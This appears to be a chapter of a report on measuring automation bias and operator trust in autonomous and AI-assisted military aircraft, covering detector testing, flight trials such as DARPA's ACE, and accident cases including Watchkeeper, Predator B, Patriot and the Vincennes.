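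The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from one flight over one field are closer to one trial than to 300, so Venkat and Anjali calculated their margins of error by resampling whole recordings or locations instead of single frames. Flying six drones with the same software through the same fog doesn't give six independent results either. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment.

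Dividing the results into many groups raises the risk of finding a bias that does not exist. If the software performs equally well on 20 groups and testers check each one at the usual 5 per cent significance level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to be different. Testers should therefore collect new data on any group on which the software seems to perform worse before concluding that it is biased.

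### Searching for the boundary of failure

Testers can't cover every condition, so they may learn more by looking for where the software starts to fail. The guidebook calls this automated outlier search and boundary testing. A program runs the software in simulation, looks for unusual results and for regions where a small change in conditions produces a large change in output, and concentrates on those regions. Testers can then choose real flights near the boundary instead of repeating flights in conditions they already understand.

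On SARD, Faster R-CNN found 88 per cent of people in full light, 42 per cent with a third of the light, 8 per cent with an eighth, and none with about a twentieth. On HERIDAL, RT-DETR found 79 per cent in full light and none with a third of the light. Tests between full light and a third of it would show where each detector becomes unsafe to use, while more tests in deep darkness would add nothing new.

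A boundary search depends on the quality of its simulator, and image generators offer an alternative to traditional simulation. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, generated 5,453 artificial aerial images that varied in scene type, season and weather. They trained three vehicle detectors on each of three real datasets and tested all nine combinations on the artificial images. The detectors scored more than one percentage point below the overall average on urban scenes in all nine cases, on industrial scenes in seven and on desert scenes in two.

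To check the diagnosis, the researchers added to the training data a few thousand real images of the scene types on which the detectors had done poorly. Average precision, a score that combines misses and false alarms over all thresholds, rose in eight of the nine cases, by up to 13 percentage points. The extra images for the detector that gained most equalled about 3 per cent of its original training set.

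The cause is uncertain because of how the images were labelled. Two AI models proposed the location of each vehicle, and people then accepted or rejected the proposals, keeping 58.5 per cent of them in the artificial images. A vehicle that both models missed would have no label, so detecting it would count as a false alarm. If the models missed more vehicles in crowded cities, some of the apparent urban weakness would come from the labels. Panev and colleagues labelled the extra training images by the same method and measured these gains on the artificial images, so the detectors may partly have learned to match the labelling models. Measuring the gains on real city images that people had labelled from scratch would settle the question.

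### From a failure to its cause

Testers can't tell from biased results alone which part of the software caused the bias. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and the selection of an action. If an uncrewed jet fails to avoid another aircraft, its software may have misclassified the aircraft as a bird (perception), predicted that the aircraft would turn away (reasoning), or predicted a collision and still ranked staying on course above avoiding it (selection). Training the software on more pictures of aircraft would help only with the first error. To tell these errors apart, testers need a record of the software's output at each stage, in a form they can compare with the real situation.

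Even when perception is clearly at fault, the cause may be the algorithm or the training data. Testers normally try to tell which by testing the software on examples they kept out of training. This works badly for rare events, because developers have reused the same few examples so often that the test sets all look alike.

Some weaknesses cannot be fixed in software. Sparrow and colleagues illustrate this with a radar that detects targets by their movement. It should detect fast targets easily, so if it misses them, something is broken and engineers can fix it. With slow targets, wind can cause false alarms, and raising the threshold to remove these alarms also makes the radar miss real targets. A stationary target may be impossible to distinguish from its background. The low-light failure seems partly fixable, since extra training led to the detection of some of the people missed in the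 darkened images, but it is unknown how many of the rest are still visible in the pixels.

### Errors that depend on the operator

Tests of the software alone can show when an aid will be wrong and in which direction, but not how an operator will respond. Vinaykumar and Kamasani argue that the detector's failure in low light defeats human oversight, because a frame in which it has missed everyone looks the same on the display as a frame with nobody in it. The concern is reasonable, but they tested no operators. A supervisor who knows that the detector is poor at dusk might search the video without its help, while one who doesn't might take the lack of an alert to mean that there is nothing to find, as many of Skitka's students did when their monitor missed an event. This mistake would be automation bias only if a person could make anyone out in the dark video.

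Hundreds of false alarms caused by glare from a sunlit lake could lower an operator's compliance with the alarms. Testing the automation on images alone cannot show whether compliance would recover once the drone is back over land.

Sparrow and colleagues add that some failures can't be attributed to either the human or the machine. Each may follow a plan that would have worked if the other had followed it too. For example, a pilot and an uncrewed jet might both search the northern half of an area, each leaving the south to the other. Testing the jet's software alone would show a sensible decision and a well-flown search.

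## Flight tests with pilots and supervisors

In a flight test, unlike in a simulator, pilots know that a software mistake could kill them. They also have to monitor the software while coping with acceleration, vibration, radio calls and weather. Test programmes last for months or years, so crews have far longer to get used to the software than participants in the simulator experiments did. But flying is expensive, so flight studies have few participants, and nobody can repeat a flight exactly. Researchers also can't safely test many of the failures they would most like to see operators handle.

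### Three years in a light aircraft

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines over 200 hours of flight tests that Ribbit, a Toronto company, ran from 2021 to 2023. Ribbit is developing software to fly freight and food to hard-to-reach places. It installed the software in a two-seat Quad City Challenger 2, which could then taxi, take off, follow a route and land by itself. On some flights a safety pilot on board could switch the software off and take the controls, and on others a pilot at a ground station could. The tests took place in summer and winter, with crosswinds up to the maximum demonstrated for the aircraft.

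Ribbit flew these tests to tune and check the software and to demonstrate it to outsiders. The researchers later used the records to study trust. Three test engineers and two test pilots who had conducted the flights reviewed cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs of how closely the aircraft had followed its intended path. They estimated how much they had trusted the software during each test, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (absolutely), and how much trust they had needed to let it continue. They based these estimates partly on when the pilot had disengaged the software and whether the pilot's body language looked wary.

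Wang and colleagues interpreted these estimates using three models of trust. The performance-process-purpose model divides the grounds for trust into how well the automation performs, how it works, and what its designers intended it to do. The dispositional-situational-learned model separates a person's general attitudes, such as tolerance of risk, from current circumstances and past experience. In the IMPACTS homeostasis model, the operator leaves the automation in control while trust is above a threshold and intervenes when it is below, so either a fall in trust or a rise in the threshold can lead to an intervention.

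| Phase | Trust needed to let the software continue | What the crews described |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | Pilots sometimes took over because the software accelerated and braked too gently for them |
| Take-off | Rose with speed, then fell at a safe height | The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch, and any sudden nose-down movement after lift-off caused distrust, even if it was safe |
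| Cruise | Steady | Trust grew slowly as the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot |
| Landing | Highest | The need for trust rose quickly on the approach and fell once the aircraft had left the runway |

The taxi result shows that not every intervention is a sign of distrust. The engineers saw the software performing to its specification, and the pilots intervened because they were impatient. A tester who measured algorithm aversion by counting disengagements would have recorded it on flights where nobody thought the software was wrong. The hovering hand is also ambiguous, because a pilot near the ground has only seconds to react, so it makes sense to be ready to take over even from very reliable software.

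Better evidence of aversion comes from flights that measured the aircraft's stability. On these flights, the pilot or the software moved the controls back and forth at increasing speed. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the feeling of being in control and the stress of a rollercoaster-like ride. Some of the caution may have been reasonable, because a pilot who is already moving the controls can stop at once, whereas taking over from software takes a moment. Pilots would probably not have shown this preference in a simulator that doesn't move.

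The study is less informative about over-reliance because it covers normal flights. Researchers can show that a crew trusts software too much only by observing the crew when the software is wrong.

The crews' reconstruction of their trust is also circular. They inferred it partly from when the pilot had disengaged the software, so disengagements would be expected to coincide with too little trust. The threshold makes the model even harder to disprove, because any intervention that a fall in trust doesn't explain can be attributed to a rise in the threshold. The crews knew how each flight had ended, which may have changed how they remembered feeling about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the crews did not record their trust at the time, and conclude that models of this kind cannot yet make detailed numerical predictions.

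The evidence is weaker than the 200 hours suggest. It consists of five people's recollections, and the published graphs show trust during sample periods of taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing, not over the three years. Wang and colleagues don't report how often pilots took over. Ribbit was tuning the software as the pilots gained experience, so even a drop in takeovers might not mean that their trust had grown. Five of the seven authors work for Ribbit, and the company's commercial secrets limited what they could publish.

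### Measuring trust in an artificial dogfighter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to measure trust during flight. Its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which began in 2019, developed software to fly a fighter in close-range air combat while the pilot on board managed the wider battle. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the programme would find ways to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust in the software. Increasing trust can conflict with calibrating it. If pilots already trust the software too much, calibration means reducing their trust, and a team that counts rising trust as success may overlook the problem.

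Much of the work on trust took place at the University of Iowa, in two-seat L-29 jet trainers with sensors in the cockpit. A safety pilot in the front seat made the control movements the software called for, so the evaluation pilot in the back had the impression that the software was flying, according to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*. The evaluation pilot felt the real forces of a dogfight, but the safety pilot reduced the danger that flying was supposed to add. An evaluation pilot who knows a colleague is holding the controls has less reason to check the software.

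One of the main measures was time per disengagement, modelled on the miles per disengagement that developers of self-driving cars report. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes other measures, which Taylor worked on at SoarTech. All of these measures can change for reasons other than trust. SoarTech led the first phase of the trust research, with support from Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa (Halldale, *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*).

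| Measure | What it might indicate | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per disengagement | Willingness to leave the software in control | The software flew badly, and the pilot was right to take over |
| Eye and head tracking | How often the pilot checks on the software | Other tasks left no time to look |
| Heart rate and skin response | Anxiety about the software | Hard turns put the body under strain whoever is flying |
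| Performance on other tasks | Confidence to attend to something else | The tasks were easier at that point |

Researchers could also misread workload, another of the measures, by mistaking the effort of a difficult moment for distrust. To avoid this, they need to know which features of a dogfight affect workload. Thompson (2022) set out to identify them in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, considering features such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions.

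*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports the main published experiment from this work. Nine evaluation pilots took part in nine short live-flight scenarios, doing a mission management task while monitoring software that was apparently flying their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded disengagements, how much the pilots cross-checked the software, and their workload in real time, and validated these measures against conventional ratings as possible indicators of trust.

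This was an achievement, since most earlier studies had asked people about trust after the event. But it did not measure bias. Highland and colleagues left future work to determine whether the trust they measured was appropriate, excessive or insufficient. Ratings are also a weak check on the measures, because ratings and behaviour often diverged in simulators.

Suppose two pilots each monitor 100 two-minute dogfights, and the software starts a dangerous manoeuvre in 10 of them.

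| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in the 10 dangerous dogfights | 10 | 2 |
| Takeovers in the 90 safe dogfights | 0 | 8 |
| Time per disengagement | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

Pilot A takes over during every dangerous manoeuvre and never needlessly. Pilot B misses 80 per cent of the dangerous manoeuvres and takes over needlessly eight times, yet the programme's main metric is the same for both. To tell them apart, testers would have to work out what the software would have done if the pilot had not taken over. They could continue each flight in a simulator from the moment of takeover, with the software in control, but the accuracy of the result would depend on the simulator.

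Taylor gives a definition of miscalibrated trust, taken from Okamura and Yamada, that does take the software's reliability into account. It compares the software's actual chance of success, the pilot's own chance of success, and the pilot's estimate of the software's chance. Over-trust means

estimate of the software > pilot's own ability > software's actual reliability

and under-trust is the reverse. For example, a pilot who would succeed 80 per cent of the time, and who believes that the software succeeds 90 per cent of the time when it really manages 70, wrongly leaves it in control.

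The definition works for deciding who should fly, but it does not cover how closely to monitor the software. If the software succeeds 85 per cent of the time and the same pilot believes it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the definition does not count this as over-trust, because the software is still the better choice to fly. But the pilot may see no need to monitor it, and would then miss the 15 per cent of cases in which it fails.

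SoarTech also designed a display to keep pilots' trust in line with the software's reliability, and showed it to pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit. It indicated whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive, estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and warned of hard manoeuvres. Pilots found the offensive/defensive indicator useful. The chance of winning was difficult to compute, and the manoeuvre warning was not fully working, though Taylor expected it to be more useful in a real aircraft, where pilots feel the forces. He points out that a poor display could reduce trust in software that performs well, and that a good one must sometimes show pilots when to trust the software less.

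Another experiment suggests that pilots' opinions of the software depend on the opponent. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2022), six students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School rated the behaviour of a pilot who followed a software agent's directions in live dogfights, and the ratings varied with the difficulty of the adversary. Six people are too few to establish the size of the effect, but testers should be wary of applying ratings from easy fights to hard ones.

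### What followed the dogfighting programme

By December 2022, ACE software was flying the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports some differences from the simulation results and mentions trust-calibration flights in the X-62A planned for later in 2023. The results of those flights do not appear to be public.

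In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), officials called the results impressive but withheld the number of wins and losses for national security reasons. Edwards Air Force Base reported that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI software.

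That record is reassuring, but its value depends on the number of dogfights. If there were 20, for instance, a safety pilot might still need to intervene in up to 14 per cent of dogfights, by the calculation used earlier for software that never fails in a test. Engineers also sometimes changed the flight control software within a day, so the dogfights may not all have tested the same software.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a study partly funded by ACE, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots carry out combat tasks during live manoeuvres while software appeared to be in control. A system designed to help the pilots divide their attention improved their performance and reduced their workload. It also raised their trust in the software, which is an improvement only if they had trusted the software too little before.

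In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. F-16s with this kit will support Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, a new programme on combat between several aircraft at longer range. Its incoming manager, Patrick Highland, led the study of nine pilots and so knows how to measure trust in flight, but the announcement contains no results on trust. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had intercepted a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights of the X-62A, using targeting information from an operational sensor, according to AIN's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-controlled Fighter Intercept* (2026).

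### Directing uncrewed jets in 2026

In the dogfighting experiments, the pilot sat in the aircraft that the software was flying, or seemed to be flying. In the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, the operator directs a separate jet from another cockpit or from the ground.

| Uncrewed jet | Operator | What the published accounts disclose |
|---|---|---|
| YFQ-42A | On the ground | Four hours of autonomous flight, with accurate commands from the autonomy software to the aircraft |
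| MQ-20, standing in for a combat aircraft | In an F-35 cockpit on the ground | A 3.5-hour flight, with tactical commands sent from a tablet |
| YFQ-44A | In an F-22 in the air | High-level directives, which the jet turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks |

Collins Aerospace supplied Sidekick, the YFQ-42A's software, and Airforce Technology reports that the software worked with the jet's mission systems. It also reports that Autonodyne made the tablet used in the F-35 test and that communications reached beyond the line of sight. These results are useful to engineers, but neither account includes any measure of what the operator trusted, checked or missed.

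Published accounts of the October flight with the F-22 also give no measures of how the pilot behaved. Stassis lists six participating organisations, including a test and evaluation squadron, the Experimental Operations Unit and the programme's software branch. The Air Force plans to use the data for software integration, developmental testing and future concepts. It may have measured the pilot's behaviour and kept the results private, as DARPA did with the score of its dogfights.

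Each of the three tests involved only one uncrewed jet, so none could have revealed system-wide trust. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports a single uncrewed jet for the F-22 flight.

The different settings suggest a useful experiment. An operator in a parked F-35 can give an uncrewed jet full attention, while an F-22 pilot also has to fly. The same pilots could direct the same jet on the same mission, once from a parked cockpit and once from the air. The difference in how often they checked the jet would show how much flying increases reliance. Most of the equipment already exists. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* describes an F-22 pilot directing an MQ-20 with a tablet in October 2025, and a tablet can record every command and when it was given.

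### When the testers are biased

Test pilots are more skilled than most of the pilots who will use the aircraft, and their job is to look for faults. A test pilot who expects new software to fail will probably watch it more closely than a squadron pilot who has flown with it uneventfully for a year. Results from test pilots are therefore likely to understate omission errors in service. They may also understate workload, because an expert can manage a confusing display that would overwhelm someone less skilled.

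Test pilots also know more about the software. Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied test pilots' trust in a system that automatically pulls a fighter up before it hits the ground. That trust depended partly on training that let the pilots assess the system's reliability for themselves, which a squadron pilot may have little chance to do. It also depended on the system having no nuisance activations and on its manoeuvres resembling those a pilot would choose. Like the Ribbit pilots who disliked gentle braking, these pilots judged how the system flew as well as whether it was safe.

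Ratings can add further bias. The best-known scale in flight testing is the Cooper-Harper scale, which George Cooper and Robert Harper published in 1969. A pilot performs a specified task, such as holding formation, and then answers a series of questions. An aircraft the pilot can't control gets a 10. If the pilot can control it but can't perform adequately with a tolerable workload, it gets 7 to 9. Adequate but unsatisfactory handling gets 4 to 6, and handling that needs no improvement gets 1 to 3.

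The questions make pilots explain their ratings in similar terms, but the answers remain subjective. A skilled pilot may correct for poor handling without noticing the effort and give a 3, while another gives the same aircraft a 7. Averaging the two gives a 5, which matches neither pilot's experience and hides the disagreement. Testers should report every rating, along with the pilot's comments and how accurately the pilot performed the task.

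Adapting such a scale to the supervision of autonomous aircraft would create a worse problem, because omission errors would improve the score. If an uncrewed jet left part of its search area unsearched and the supervisor didn't notice, the supervisor would report a successful search and an easy workload. That rating would be better than one from a supervisor who had noticed the gap and worked to correct it.

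The people who build or manage a system often help to judge it, and they usually want it to succeed. When a result is unclear, even an honest person with a stake in it may interpret it generously, or blame a failure on bad weather and leave it out of the total. Test pilots can acquire a stake too. In a project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin throughout 2025 to build AI models that could dodge missiles, according to Aerospace America. Helping to build software teaches pilots how it works, but it can also make the software's faults harder for them to see or report.

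Demonstrations have a different purpose from tests, and they give little opportunity for automation bias to appear. Organisers typically choose the weather, rehearse the scenario and tell the operator what to expect, so the operator doesn't depend on the software to find out what is happening. Companies also have more reason to announce successful flights than failed ones. If a system completed 6 missions out of 10 and its maker announced only those 6, the public record would show no failures.

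### Independent evaluators and blinded scoring

When testers have a stake in the result, the usual remedy is to have someone else judge it. Independent evaluators should write down what counts as success before the flight, choose some of the conditions, and see the records of every flight, including those that ended early. They should be independent of the programme as well as of the company that makes the software. An Air Force squadron is independent of the company, but the Air Force wants its programme to succeed. The accounts of the October flight name participants from several test and programme organisations but do not identify who judged the results.

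Even an independent evaluator may have expectations that affect the scores. Blinded scoring addresses this by having scorers work from recordings without knowing which software was flying or how the flight ended. The Ribbit videos would suit this method well. Researchers could cut them into short clips and have outsiders record whether the pilot's hand was on the disengage switch, instead of asking the crews how much they had trusted the software.

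At least two people should score each clip, and their agreement should be corrected for chance. Suppose each scorer sees a hand on the switch in 10 per cent of clips, and they agree on 90 per cent of all clips. If they had scored at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their agreement is 8 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a corrected figure, called Cohen's kappa, of 44 per cent.

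Blinding the pilots is harder. The programme's interchangeable software would let a pilot direct the same jet with two vendors' products without being told which was in use, but the pilot might soon recognise each product by the way the jet flies.

In the L-29 arrangement, the pilot in the back can't tell whether software or the person in front is flying the aircraft. Researchers could therefore fly the same manoeuvres twice, telling the evaluation pilot once that software was flying and once that the safety pilot was. If evaluation pilots took over more often when they believed that software was flying, the manoeuvres could not be the reason. This would show whether the Ribbit pilots' dislike of violent movements under software control was algorithm aversion or a reasonable wish to keep hold of the controls. The pilots would have to agree beforehand to some deception, and learn the truth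 afterwards.

### Planting faults in flight

Independent evaluators and blinded scorers cannot find over-reliance if the software makes no mistakes during the test. Testers can plant a fault without telling the operator when it will happen, as researchers do in simulators, but in flight they have to make sure that missing the fault won't harm the operator.

The safest faults to introduce affect only information. For example, with all weapons simulated, testers could make the display label a friendly training aircraft as hostile while a radio call correctly identifies it. An operator who then orders an attack makes a commission error without endangering anyone. To test for an omission error, testers could have an uncrewed jet report that it has finished a search when the map shows a strip it has not covered.

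A planted fault in the jet's movement needs more safeguards. Testers could let the jet drift slowly out of its assigned area in empty airspace, with a ground controller who knows about the fault and takes over at a fixed boundary. The controls that end the test must work independently of the software under test, and the planted fault must not affect them. Any safety pilot beside the operator should know the limits but preferably not exactly when the fault will occur, because a sudden change in the pilot's posture could alert the operator.

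Some of the most important faults are too dangerous to stage with real aircraft, such as an uncrewed jet turning towards the pilot's own aircraft at close range. One compromise is to fly a real aircraft against simulated hazards. The X-62A has flown against simulated adversaries, so the pilot felt real acceleration but could not hit the opponent. Testers could similarly set up a collision course with a simulated aircraft, or treat a height of 3,000 metres as the ground, and see whether the pilot takes over in time.

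Even safe faults have to be rare, because each one makes pilots more watchful, as in simulators. Pilots who have agreed to a test with planted faults may be watchful from the start. If nine pilots each faced one fault and three missed it, the miss rate would be 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 70 per cent. Flight tests this small can't estimate the miss rate precisely, but they can help to check a larger simulator study if the same pilots face the same fault in both and testers compare how long they take to notice it.

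## Accident investigations

Accident investigators study how people respond to real dangers and unplanned faults, and can often compare recorded data with what the crew remember. Flight testers cannot let an aircraft crash to find out whether its pilot would notice the danger in time. The losses of two uncrewed aircraft, a British Watchkeeper and an American Predator B, show how people respond to automation that flies an aircraft. Two air-defence disasters show how people respond to automation that identifies targets, although the aircraft shot down had people on board.

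### A landing the software missed

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone that takes off and lands by itself while a crew supervises from a ground station. On 13 June 2018, Watchkeeper WK050 came in to land at Aberporth in west Wales. According to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*, it touched down beyond the planned point and its computer failed to register the landing. As the drone neared the end of the runway, the computer abandoned the landing and powered up the engine, and the drone climbed away. The pilot cut the engine 12 metres above the ground, and the drone glided over a road and hit a tree near a school. If the pilot had left the engine running, the drone would have completed its go-around and the crew could have commanded another approach.

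A UK government inquiry (2016) into an earlier Watchkeeper crash describes how the flight computer recognises a landing. The main wheels have no switch to detect contact with the ground. Once the laser altimeters measure a height below one metre, the computer checks for the movements a landing normally causes: an upward jolt as the main wheels hit and a downward tilt as the nose wheel follows. If the difference between the two measurements passes a threshold, and the drone has not bounced, the computer pushes the nose down and idles the engine. If it detects no touchdown in time, it takes off again. The nose wheel has a switch that responds to the ground, but the computer does not use it to detect a landing. The switch only stops the drone's laser and radar from operating on the ground.

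Like other decision aids, the Watchkeeper's touchdown detector can miss a real event or register a false one. In 2018 it missed a real landing. In 2014, FlightGlobal reports, turbulence caused the computer on another Watchkeeper, WK031, to register a touchdown while the drone was still in the air, so it pitched forward and crashed. The system indicated to the crew that the drone had landed, and they learned of the crash from a call on the airfield's radio frequency. Moving the detector's threshold would make one error less likely and the other more likely, so testers need to measure both whenever engineers change it.

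Forces News does not report why the pilot of WK050 cut the engine, so it is unclear whether the pilot showed a bias. If the pilot distrusted a go-around that was working properly, this was a form of algorithm aversion. But a pilot who sees a drone land and then accelerate towards the end of the runway has good reason to think the software has failed. The software had failed to recognise the landing, although the go-around would probably have saved the aircraft. The pilot had very little time to work this out.

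An earlier crash is just as hard to classify. In November 2015, a crew at Boscombe Down selected "master override" after their Watchkeeper, WK006, had twice failed to land safely, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). The drone then hit the runway with its nose pointing 35 degrees down. Master override makes the computer continue a landing despite any fault that would normally stop it, unless the crew abort. With the override on, if the computer detects a laser altimeter problem late in the approach, it starts checking for a touchdown at 20 metres instead of one. If it wrongly detects a touchdown at that height, the drone has much further to fall. The crew's decision could be classed as over-trust in the landing software or distrust of its decisions to abort, depending on what they thought the override would do.

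The displays and controls made the drone's behavior harder to understand. The inquiry into the 2015 crash notes that two of the narrower overrides, for ground proximity and altitude deviation, were known to be swapped. If a crew overrode one particular reason for aborting and that fault then occurred, the screen showed that the landing had been aborted while the drone continued to land. Operators who misjudge such a system may simply have believed its labels and messages.

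After two more Watchkeeper crashes in 2017, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised the Ministry of Defence and the aircraft's manufacturer, Thales. Janes quotes him as saying that they did not fully understand how Watchkeeper worked, used simulation too little, and gave its crews a "disproportionate level of complexity". Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* reports that a computer failure caused the second of those crashes and that inadequate training contributed to it.

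Two tests before deployment could have exposed the problems of June 2018. Engineers could have simulated thousands of landings, varying the touchdown point, the wind and the force of impact, and counted how often the software missed a touchdown or detected one that hadn't happened. They could then have put crews in a simulator, made the software miss a landing, and recorded how many let the drone go around. Some crews should also face a go-around that really is failing, so that testers can tell good judgement from a habit of never intervening.

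### A stopped engine over Arizona

The fullest public account of a drone crash caused by confusion between crew and automation comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 3.50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The pilot worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, which flew the drone under contract.

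NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Each console had a lever whose function depended on whether that console was flying the drone. On the flying console, pushing the lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve, and moving it to the middle closed the valve. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle. Anyone transferring control to the camera console therefore had to push its lever forward first, or the engine would stop.

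The pilot's console froze that night. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), he was in a hurry and switched to the camera console without using the checklist, which included a step to match the levers on the two consoles. Recorded data show the transfer at 3:32:57 and an engine-out warning on a display four seconds later. The ground station lost all data from the drone at 3:35:03, so the crew had about two minutes to understand the warning and restart the engine.

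The crew did not know that the engine had stopped. The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but could not tell why, and a technician in the ground station recalled the pilot saying that the second console had frozen too. The technician heard the warning tone and thought it meant they had lost the satellite link, because every fault produced the same tone. The crew then switched off the ground transmitter to make the drone follow its lost-link procedure, in which it was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route until they regained contact.

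The drone began to fly the lost-link route, but without an engine it could only descend. It had also shut down its satellite link and transponder to save battery power. The NTSB found that the second console had not frozen, and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly. The crew lost the means to restart it when they cut the link.

The crew seems to have shown automation bias, because they expected an automatic procedure to save the drone even though its loss of height and the engine warning suggested it would fail. But the evidence against the procedure was hard to see. The camera console's main screen did not show engine data, because camera operators did not need it. The engine warning appeared on a lower display among other highlighted warnings that the system did not rank by urgency.

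The crew may also have trusted the second console too little. A log recorded 16 freezes since December 2005, affecting both consoles, so the crew could reasonably have suspected another freeze when the drone failed to respond as expected. If the first console's failure made the pilot doubt the second, this was the pull-down effect, though the doubt was fairly reasonable.

The NTSB attributed the accident to the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor, whose presence was a condition of letting this pilot fly. It listed the repeated freezes, the manufacturer's maintenance procedures and the operating agency's weak oversight as contributing factors. Its statement of probable cause mentions neither automation bias nor trust. The instructor was in a hangar across the ramp when the pilot phoned him. When he reached the ground station, he saw that the levers were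 in the wrong positions, but the drone had already descended out of radio range.

The pilot's limited training could explain the error without any bias. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no lever that needs matching in this way, but only 27 on the Predator B. He had missed five training events, including the two on handover procedures. No Predator B simulator existed at the time, so he had done all his training with the real aircraft.

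A simple ground test could have exposed the danger. Testers could have frozen the pilot's console without warning while a Predator B's engine was running, watched whether crews matched the levers before switching consoles, and timed how long they took to notice that the engine had stopped. Testing only with experts who always followed the checklist would have made the design look safe. There had been a warning in July 2004, when the engine of a similar drone operated by the US Coast Guard stopped after its crew switched positions. That crew restarted it.

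### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides interceptors towards those identified as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, attributes both shootdowns partly to excessive trust in the system.

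Patriot can identify an object from its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to a coded radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). In automatic engagement mode, it fires at a threat unless an operator, who is "on the loop", stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it picks out the threat and an operator, who is "in the loop", decides whether to fire. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft.

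Kahn and colleagues trace the operators' trust to how the Army used the system. Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default and noted that operators have very little time to decide once Patriot has classified a target as a ballistic missile. Critics said that training relied on rote drills and gave operators too little practice in judgement. Patriot had also been considered a success in the 1991 Gulf War. Acting quickly on the system's advice makes sense against an incoming missile but is dangerous when the target might be a friendly aircraft.

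The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that a series of human and machine failures had led to the incidents. It criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as unsuited to the mission. CSET attributes the explicit diagnosis of automation bias to a later researcher, who called the operators' trust uncritical. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article, reports that the inquiry into the Tornado's loss likewise found faults in identification logic, procedures and equipment.

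Whether the operators made commission errors depends on what else they knew. If they had no working IFF response and no radio contact with the aircraft, they may have had little to check the system's label against. In that case, training them to be more sceptical would have helped less than giving them another source of information.

A realistic test would also have needed mostly friendly aircraft, because operators who drill mainly against hostile ones learn that the system's hostile labels are usually right. Testers could have simulated this traffic, let the software misidentify a few friendly aircraft, and provided a radio report or flight plan that revealed each mistake. The share of these misidentifications that operators accepted would have been a direct measure of automation bias.

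### The crew of the Vincennes

In 1988, the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship carried AEGIS, an air-defence system with much the same functions as Patriot. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending.

The crew had reason to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had suggested an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before. So they may have interpreted a display that was ambiguous, or that they had only partly read, as confirmation of the attack they feared.

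Kahn and colleagues present the case as a bias against automation, in contrast to the Patriot operators' trust in it. But they also write that the crew did not seem to recognise what their system was showing. People who misread a display have not rejected its advice, and more trust in the system would not have helped if the crew believed it showed a descending aircraft. The case would fit the definition of algorithm aversion only if the crew had read the display correctly and then disregarded it.

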